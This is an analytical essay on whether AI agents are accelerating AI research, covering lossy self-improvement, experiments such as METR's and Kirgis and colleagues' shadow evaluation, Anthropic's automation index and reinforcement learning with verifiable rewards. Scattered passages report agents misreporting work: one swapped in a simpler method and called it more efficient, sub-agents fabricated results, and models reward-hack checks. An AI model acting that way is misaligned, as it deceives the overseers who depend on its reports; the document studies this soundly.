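A frontier training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers during the run doesn't shorten it. Laboratories can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving one model through post-training instead of pretraining a new one. More efficient training also helps. If a capability needs a third as much compute as it did a year ago, the same chips can reach it in one month instead of three. This saves time only if the laboratory stops after one month instead of using all three to train a better model, and competition makes that difficult.

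A shortage of training data could also slow the loop, especially in fields where models can't easily check their own work.

### Lossy self-improvement

Amdahl's law sets no limit on how fast the automated work can become, but Lambert doubts that adding agents will make it arbitrarily fast. In his Interconnects post on "lossy self-improvement", he argues that similar models draw on the same range of ideas, so more agents bring more repetition.

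Suppose a model could think of 100 useful ideas, and each agent comes up with one of them at random. Ten agents would find between nine and ten different ideas on average, and 100 agents would find about 63. A thousand agents would find practically all 100, so the last tenfold increase in labour would yield only about 1.6 times as many ideas. The λ in Jones's equation is meant to account for such duplication, but a constant λ may understate it, because here adding agents yields almost nothing once nearly all the ideas have been found.

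Coordination is also a problem. Lambert says a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, but that few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same limit.

Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment that supports part of this. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. They found some improvements very cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Extra spending on human work kept producing gains for longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it shows that agents can run out of ideas quickly, but not how often they do.

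A laboratory could reduce repetition by using several different models, or by sending agents to search in different directions. A stronger reply is that each new model may have a larger pool of ideas. The agents in METR's test ran out of improvements they could find, but a more capable successor might find new ones. Progress would then depend on how much the pool grows with each new model, because running more copies of the same model doesn't enlarge it.

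Lambert also thinks the research that agents can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's loss, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. In post-training, he estimates that over 90% of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of models, and says it never changed his job. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises a related worry, that self-improvement might fizzle out because evaluation methods can't keep up with the models.

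AI research may suffer less from this than most fields, because agents can test whether a change makes them better at further AI research. But that test is slower and noisier than measuring the loss. Lambert also expects friction because people will keep control of research budgets, though he doesn't think this will slow progress very much.

The frictions Lambert describes are real, but they don't establish his forecast that progress will look more like a straight line. With enough compute for experiments, even a wasteful loop accelerates as long as λ is larger than β. Lambert gives good reasons to expect a low λ, but he would also need to show that it is lower than β or that it will fall as the agents multiply.

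### Progress in spurts

These limits needn't all take effect at once, so progress could come in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. For example, agents can quickly improve kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip, because timing one takes little compute. But a kernel already running at half the chip's maximum speed can double only once more. Even doubling the speed of every kernel in a training run would equal less than eight months of progress at the threefold yearly rate (arithmetic).

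Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the spurts will be largest where results take little compute to check, such as running finished models more efficiently or getting better answers out of them. They expect AI to help less with new network designs, which take a lot of compute to test. This matters a great deal if the future resembles the history that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, in which the switch from LSTMs to Transformers produced 72% of the gains they could account for, again on a logarithmic scale. AI could make all the small improvements much faster, and progress could still depend on another change of that size.

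But a large change doesn't have to take much compute to test. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. These models take more compute to run, but Epoch AI's cost estimates assume that training each of OpenAI's early ones took only 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the model it was built on. If AI researchers could find changes like that themselves, one spurt of progress could lead to another without many more chips.

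## How much AI research AI systems do now

Whether AI systems could find the next large change themselves depends on which parts of research they can already do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of its researchers' coding agents, which are models that write and run code by themselves, by phase of research. The phases, taken from a list by Epoch AI, are deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January and has grown since, and agents now do much more troubleshooting and monitoring of runs. High-level planning is still very little of their output.

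By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the time people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But these figures measure effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total.

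In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

### Choosing what to work on

Choosing a research question is the hardest step to test, because it can take months to find out whether a question was worth asking. Anthropic tested a smaller choice, the next step within an investigation. From working sessions between January and March 2026, it collected 129 moments when a researcher using Claude had taken a wrong approach and later corrected it. It showed several Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred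 the idea from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the idea from Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

The researcher had chosen badly in all 129 cases, so the models only had to improve on a known mistake. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already good, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview scored 20% on those moments, and researchers' decisions were split evenly between good and bad, the judge would prefer its suggestions about 42% of the time overall. That figure would exceed half only if over two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were mistakes. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same mistakes, but Claude was still judging Claude models' suggestions.

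Some researchers have let AI propose whole projects. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a chain of six agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude models writing and running the code. The agents produced ideas by combining pairs of published papers. Trehan and Chopra started with more than 135 papers and ended up with four ideas, after AI reviewers rated the candidates and the researchers who wrote the original papers commented on them. Even with that help, three of the four projects failed. The failure rate is out of date because these were 2025 models, but the experiment shows how much human selection can go into "autonomous" research before it starts.

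### Designing the experiment

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents design research without giving them a score to optimize. They took the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was prepared for.

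Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented chips for experiments and full web access to work on questions that researchers had studied for their own papers. Those researchers then graded the results as they would any conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation". Its advantages are that the agents can't look up the answer and the graders have spent months on the same question.

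Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first hypotheses were quite good and resembled the original authors' early ideas. The problems began when the agents tested them, mostly on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand. When a weak test gave a disappointing result, they dropped the idea and moved to a less ambitious one. The agent on the personas project had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

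Agents can design good experiments when they have a clear target. On an AI safety problem, Anthropic's agents designed every experiment themselves and did far better than two human researchers, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Unlike in the NeurIPS projects, the agents could check after each experiment whether they were getting closer to the target.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were grading, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are also known to think that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. But neither paper came close to being accepted. When the team repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, the new agent also ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new, though it did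 find a real dataset to work with. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models because Anthropic had limited what Fable 5 would do in frontier AI research.

### Writing the code

The same experiment is some of the best independent evidence that AI can now do the engineering. The agents set up their own machines, wrote and debugged the code, and produced complete papers. The only technical obstacle they couldn't get past was a bug in the software that ran them, which the team fixed. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

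Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Other automated tools wrote some of the rest, so people wrote less than the figure suggests. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

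Quality is harder to measure. A separate instance of Claude judged a session successful if the agent had clearly finished the job without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and is now about as good. People can't review code as fast as it now arrives, and Anthropic uses Claude for some of the reviewing too. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old code changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

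OpenAI's figures give a better idea of how much help agents still need. Its success rates also generally rose from January to July, but over about six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A laboratory therefore couldn't leave these agents alone and expect the same success rate. However, OpenAI doesn't distinguish a one-line correction from a complete change of plan, and an agent that needs several interventions might still save a person most of a day.

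Code that runs may also test the wrong thing. One of Trehan and Chopra's failed projects was meant to combine two published methods for planning inside a simulated world. When the training run hit a time limit with 1% of its steps complete, the coding agent replaced the new method with a simpler standard one and described the change as more efficient. The program then worked, but it no longer tested the idea. Kirgis and colleagues' newer agents handled the engineering much better, though they too forgot instructions as the days went on. Both of the agents' papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have gotten them rejected without a review.

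### Running it

AI agents have improved most on tasks where they can run something, measure the result and try again. Anthropic gives each model it releases code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to get a fourfold speed-up.

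Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Code for a frontier model has already been heavily optimized, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs will get 52 times faster. Mythos Preview's speed-up was 13 times the person's, but that doesn't make it 13 times as good, because speed-ups multiply. Three fourfold improvements in a row would give a 64-fold speed-up, slightly more than Mythos Preview achieved. The models can still be compared with each other because they all did the same task.

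Agents have also become good at rerunning other people's experiments. In the CORE-Bench test, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later.

At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest in data going back to January 2025. The company's compute also grew a lot in that time, so the increase isn't due to agents alone. Researchers are also asking other teams for technical help less often. One team has stopped holding its help sessions because agents now solve so many of the problems.

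OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and had saved researchers several weeks. This is recursive self-improvement in the loose sense. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which describes its abilities and risks, doesn't mention this work.

Long projects also require budgeting time and money, which the agents in the NeurIPS experiment did badly. Both Claude agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own reviewer was still rejecting the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money trying out ideas, so it could afford only a few rounds of writing.

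### Judging the result

Each Claude agent in that experiment could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never accepted a draft, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it listed fatal problems next to minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. They rarely started again with a fresh copy of the model that knew nothing of the failed attempts, although they had that option.

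If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, a laboratory could use their verdicts to train agents, which might then improve quickly at open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers the AI reviewers judged were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

The team found no attempt by the agents to hide or misrepresent results in the final papers. Copies of the model that did smaller jobs made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Trehan and Chopra found that older models tended to report success despite obvious failures.

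Trehan and Chopra's one successful project led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a new conference that required an AI system as first author and accepted 48 of 254 papers. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers thought the paper was barely good enough to accept. People had edited it to tone down its claims. Conference acceptance is also weak evidence of a paper's quality. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process ran again.

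In a smaller episode that came closer to self-improvement, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to study what had gone wrong in some early trial runs and improve the software that guided the agents. The model gave too much weight to a single example and changed rules throughout the software without fixing the main problems. The agents had made much the same mistake in their research.

This weakness matters more if AI progress relies heavily on good judgement. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and that in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Claude is already good at that. On this view, people could make the few decisions that need good judgement and leave the rest to agents. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier research is open-ended. But if rare changes matter as much as Gundlach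 and colleagues found, those few human decisions could still determine how fast AI progresses.

### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a measure of AI automation across all its research. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

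Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other records of work, which include only what people wrote down. Someone who writes that Claude fixed a training run may leave out the three times somebody had to correct it. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to come only from omissions like that, but the exact share is uncertain.

The index also can't be converted into a measure of how much AI speeds up research. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead. It could be smaller if Claude leads many tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, since those raise the share without speeding up development of the next model.

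*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking several other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff. That share should rise as agents replace researchers' work, but it would also rise if a company just ran bigger experiments, so it would need to be read alongside other evidence. The larger problem is access to evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes what is available as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

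### More code, faster tasks, faster progress

Claims about how much AI helps research often mix up how much code people produce, how quickly they finish a task, and how quickly AI models improve. Suppose a researcher spends ten days on a project: four writing code, two waiting for experiments, and four deciding what to try and what the results mean. If an agent writes the code in half a day, eight times faster, the project still takes six and a half days, so it goes only about one and a half times as fast.

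If the agent also adds tests and charts that nobody would otherwise have had time to make, the amount of code increases again, but the project takes just as long. If every researcher in the laboratory speeds up like this, they'll want to run more experiments on the same chips and will have to wait longer for them. The models would then improve less than one and a half times as fast.

AI systems do some work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic wouldn't have assigned someone to this work for four years, so the fixes didn't bring the next model four years closer.

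The fourfold uplift that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration is an estimate of how much faster individuals work. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The poll sensibly counted only projects they would have been doing anyway, but respondents still had to imagine months without a tool they use every day, and Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower.

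A 2025 trial by METR gives good reason to distrust such answers. It randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI. Models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's work. The developers had thought AI was making them faster. Agents have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is a poor guide to AI's effect today, but people may be no better now at estimating their own productivity.

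In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised another staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a report on its models' risks. METR objected to the number of people in the survey, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Some of the gap between Anthropic's fourfold figure and the smaller gains in METR's own survey could reflect a real difference, since Anthropic's researchers had access to a stronger model and knew how to use it.

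Anthropic's staff have since reported far larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into a faster company.

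### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Anthropic's published estimates of its overall pace are much lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes its August risk report, which said that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two times, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave 1.7.

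For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half METR employees worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

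METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR's data included three models that Anthropic hadn't released.

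The result depends heavily on choices made in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

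METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, and it guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the rise, the pace would have been 1.2 without that contribution. The additional help from AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), far below 12 times or even four. AI's total contribution is somewhat larger, because the baseline already includes some help that researchers were getting from AI before October 2025.

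Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several of METR's own doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Even a real doubling wouldn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because a single large improvement in tools could also cause a doubling.

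Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, which is the hardest problem for outsiders. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and agreed with many of its conclusions. His reason is plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that METR itself found difficult to interpret.

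Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still use AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. It found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, it changed its mind several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion.

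## Why gains may concentrate in software

An index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate AI progress, a concern METR raised at Anthropic. But models may also actually learn these tasks faster than others, because they can practise with automatic checks.

### Practice with an automatic check

*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on machine-generated training tasks, describes the usual procedure for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at each task, an automatic check scores each attempt 1 or 0, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like those that passed more likely.

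Some common algorithms compare each attempt's score with the average for the same task. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task.

Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that are hard for the current model but not impossible. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that sell them training tasks. Several wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer might replace a task with a harder one once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to build. Mechanize, one of the start-ups, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, so a badly made task can waste compute worth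 more than the task cost to build.

The check must also be hard to pass with a wrong answer. Training raises the probability that a model's answer passes, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that this goal treats wrong answers that pass the same as correct ones. A model that solves 60% of its tasks and passes the other 40% with wrong answers gets the same score as a model that solves them all. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the project in which somebody has already fixed it. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such tricks as a top requirement, and one said that it takes "many many iterations" to get right.

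Checks can also reject correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats both kinds of error as random noise and adjusts the scores to compensate. Suppose a check accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Right answers then score 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from every score and dividing by 0.7 restores the averages to 1 and 0. But this works only if the error rates are known and fairly stable. A model that finds a way to get wrong answers accepted will use it repeatedly, so the share of wrong answers that pass will rise during training.

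### Four kinds of check

Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Verification is ideal when everyone agrees on what a good answer is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely matches the quality of the answer, and the score shows which of two decent answers is better. Most tests of AI lack this last property because each answer either passes or fails, but averaging over many questions gives a finer score.

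*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable domains. Two of these look very different from medicine and business:

| Check | Time to get a result | Cost of one more check | How a bad answer can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test for code | Usually seconds | Almost nothing | The test misses a case, or the code works but is badly written |
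| Formal proof | Usually seconds or minutes | Almost nothing | The proof is valid, but of a slightly different claim |
| Drug trial | Often years | Very high, since it needs patients and staff | Chance, or harm that appears only later |
| Business strategy | Months or years | Real money, and nobody can rerun the same year | Luck, a weak rival or a growing economy |

Formal proofs are the hardest of these to fake, because a proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step follows from the rules. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

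A computer that runs a test every ten seconds would finish about 16 million tests during one five-year drug trial. A rich company could run many trials at once, but it would still have to wait five years for the results before using them to design the next round. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to think of but years to test.

Wei points out that tasks that are hard to check can become much easier to check with some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Developers are trying something similar in medicine with rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer should contain. A rubric might give points for asking which other drugs a patient takes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that rubrics have consistently improved results on medical reasoning and scientific questions,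 compared with asking a model for one overall verdict.

But a rubric measures whether an answer agrees with the doctors who wrote the rubric, and patients may still do badly when an answer scores well. A rubric could therefore help a model match good doctors, but it would be a poor guide to treatments no doctor has thought of.

### The written record and the laboratories' priorities

Programmers also leave an unusually full record of their work. Reed (2026) observes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the text of a program *is* the program, so a model that has learned to predict code can write it. For most jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. A model can write convincingly about strategy for the board game Dominion and still play it badly. Reed compares this with training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Even the record of programming has gaps, because programmers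 often don't write down the reasons for a design.

Companies have also chosen to work on coding first. OpenAI trained o1, the model that started the current wave of reinforcement learning, on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. According to Barber and Denain, these are still the most common training tasks. Coding tools have a large market, they speed up the companies' own research, and staff who use them every day soon notice their flaws.

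Some of software's lead therefore comes from choices that companies could change. Companies are already buying many more tasks in routine office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. To create these tasks, developers often build copies of real websites and programs. A simple copy costs about $20,000, and a convincing copy of a product like Slack, the workplace messaging service, costs about $300,000. Those prices are small for a frontier laboratory, so lack of money is unlikely to keep AI out of routine office work for long.

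### Better algorithms or better data

Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency include gains from better training data, so Epoch AI calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer. The source of a gain affects how widely it spreads, because a better training algorithm could help with almost anything a model learns, while a new collection of programming exercises mostly helps with programming.

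Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data account for a large part of the gains credited to algorithms. His main example is the Chinese model Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same design. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to a larger training set that closely matches the skills people test. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. He admits that he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence, and suggests testing the claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same amount of compute.

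Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small version of this experiment, using public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. In the largest runs, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 44. But the reported yearly gain from changing both at once works out to a factor of only about 15 over the six years, so the two kinds of improvement probably overlap.

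The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards. Small models probably benefit more from carefully selected text, and many new designs help mainly by making much larger training runs possible. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gains to changes in design and scaling, but they measured how well models predict a fixed kind of text, so they would have missed much of the benefit of training on better text.

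One odd result supports the idea that gains from data stay close to the data. The Pile, a later text collection, includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, yet models trained on it did worse than models trained on the 2019 collection. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and the extra material may have been little help with those. (The podcast expects the Pile to do better in larger runs.)

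The loop doesn't necessarily slow if progress depends on data. According to the podcast, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replies that automated researchers could do much of the data work by training models on different data and comparing them. He is probably right about data for tasks with good tests. But comparing models requires a test, so automated researchers would tend to select data that improve whatever the test measures.

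### When only one kind of ability feeds the loop

In Cunningham and colleagues' model of narrow and broad capabilities, only narrow capability feeds back into the self-improvement loop, so software progress can accelerate no matter how little broad capability improves.

Whether broad capability accelerates as well depends on the pass-through, which is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. A constant pass-through, even a low one, would make broad capability accelerate along with efficiency. If the pass-through weakens as efficiency rises, broad capability may slow down instead. The condition for broad capability to accelerate is:

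*p* + (percentage change in pass-through per 1% gain in efficiency) > 1

Suppose the growth exponent *p* is 1.2 and each 1% gain in efficiency weakens the pass-through by 0.3%. Efficiency accelerates because 1.2 is above one, but broad capability doesn't because 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below one.

After ten doublings of efficiency, the difference is large:

- The growth rate of efficiency is 2^(10 × 0.2) = 4 times what it was at the start.
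- The pass-through is 2^(−10 × 0.3), or one-eighth of its starting value.
- The growth rate of broad capability is 4 × 1/8, or half what it was.

AI progress in software would be four times as fast, while progress in legal work might slow down. Broad capability would still improve, but each doubling of efficiency would add about 19% less to it than the previous doubling.

Nobody has measured the 0.3 figure. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the pass-through for capability as a whole is hardly weakening, because ECI scores have risen by nearly the same amount with each doubling of training compute over a very wide range. But benchmarks only cover work that can be scored, so this is weak evidence about work without clear scores, where the pass-through is most likely to weaken.

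Unlike the strength of the loop itself, the result for broad capability also depends on the scale used to measure it.

Cunningham and colleagues still expect narrow acceleration to come before broad acceleration. Agents might be very good at raising benchmark scores but much worse at finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn quickly in unfamiliar settings. In that case, AI might solve old problems in mathematics and find new materials by computer, while progress in messier fields stays slow.

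### Reed's case for deployment

Reed gives a reason why the pass-through might be weak. He argues that even complete automation of AI research wouldn't quickly produce an AI that surpasses people at everything, for these reasons:

1. It is impossible to get good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
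4. Simulations can't supply the missing data.
5. So models will have to get most of it by working in the real economy.

The title of Reed's essay refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. He expects an isolated laboratory's scores on its own tests to keep improving, while the work those tests represent improves much less.

Reed's evidence that models need practice is that their abilities are uneven. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to practise law. Mechanize says one of its engineers typically spends a week building a training environment to fix a single weakness in a frontier model. He argues that companies wouldn't pay for so many separate fixes if ability in one field spread easily to others.

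They might pay because a targeted fix is the quickest way to improve a product, even if general ability is also rising. Pretraining also gave models many skills that nobody specifically trained. So the premise does not always hold, and experiments on transfer between fields are a better test of it than purchasing decisions.

#### Buying the data

Reed is confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He thinks most jobs are in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

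AI companies are trying to solve this problem by spending money on it. Barber and Denain cite a report in *The Information* that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion could buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, ignoring the cost of the simulated software. AI companies also partner with companies that know a field well, such as Benchling in biology and Shopify in retail.

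This is a good answer for work with agreed standards, such as filing an expense report, where an accountant can describe the steps and write a test for whether they were done correctly. It is weaker for the drone, because an expert can describe a good design but can't know which one will work at the front. Reed concedes that a company could create the missing data by building factories and having workers wear cameras, but he counts this as taking part in the economy, which is expensive and slow.

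Millidge finds these purchases discouraging. He argues that if experts have to demonstrate every skill, models still lack the core ability to learn that a general intelligence would need. The effort reminds him of the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers tried to write down specialists' knowledge by hand.

#### Learning from fewer examples

A person can learn a new job from far fewer examples than a model needs, so better learning methods might remove most of the need for data. Reed replies that even a thousandfold improvement in learning achieves nothing if there is no relevant data. That is true, but such cases are rare. A new restaurant manager, for example, has never run that restaurant but already knows something about staff, money and customers.

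Models that learn from less data would also be much quicker to deploy. A developer that needs records from 100,000 workplaces to teach a model a job has to persuade a large part of an industry to share them, whereas a few friendly customers could provide enough if the model needs records from only 20.

The strongest version of this reply is that a model could keep learning after release by updating its own weights as it works. AI researchers might discover such a method while trying only to raise benchmark scores, which is the kind of spillover Cunningham and colleagues have in mind. Reed doubts that researchers confined to a data centre could tell a good method from a bad one without varied real problems.

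Laboratories could make some progress toward general learning ability by training models in some fields and testing how fast they learn others. For example, a laboratory could exclude all examples of one programming language from the training data and test how quickly a model learns it. But the laboratory would need quick, easy checks to compare methods, so it might choose a method whose models learn well from clear, immediate feedback but badly when feedback is vague or late.

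#### Simulated work

AI systems can also write the training environments. For example, the method in *ReSyn* generates both the questions and the programs that check the answers. This works well when writing a check is easier than solving the task. Cunningham and colleagues think the supply of such data could grow considerably because the work is suitable for automation. Quality is harder to guarantee. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that people often use AI to produce buggy imitation websites, and that many of these environments are useless.

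Reed has two objections to relying on simulation. The first is that an AI researcher can't write a reliable check for a task it doesn't yet understand, because it can't judge success. The second draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument about knowledge scattered among millions of people. Nobody can simulate how customers will respond to a new product, because their preferences become known only when they can buy it.

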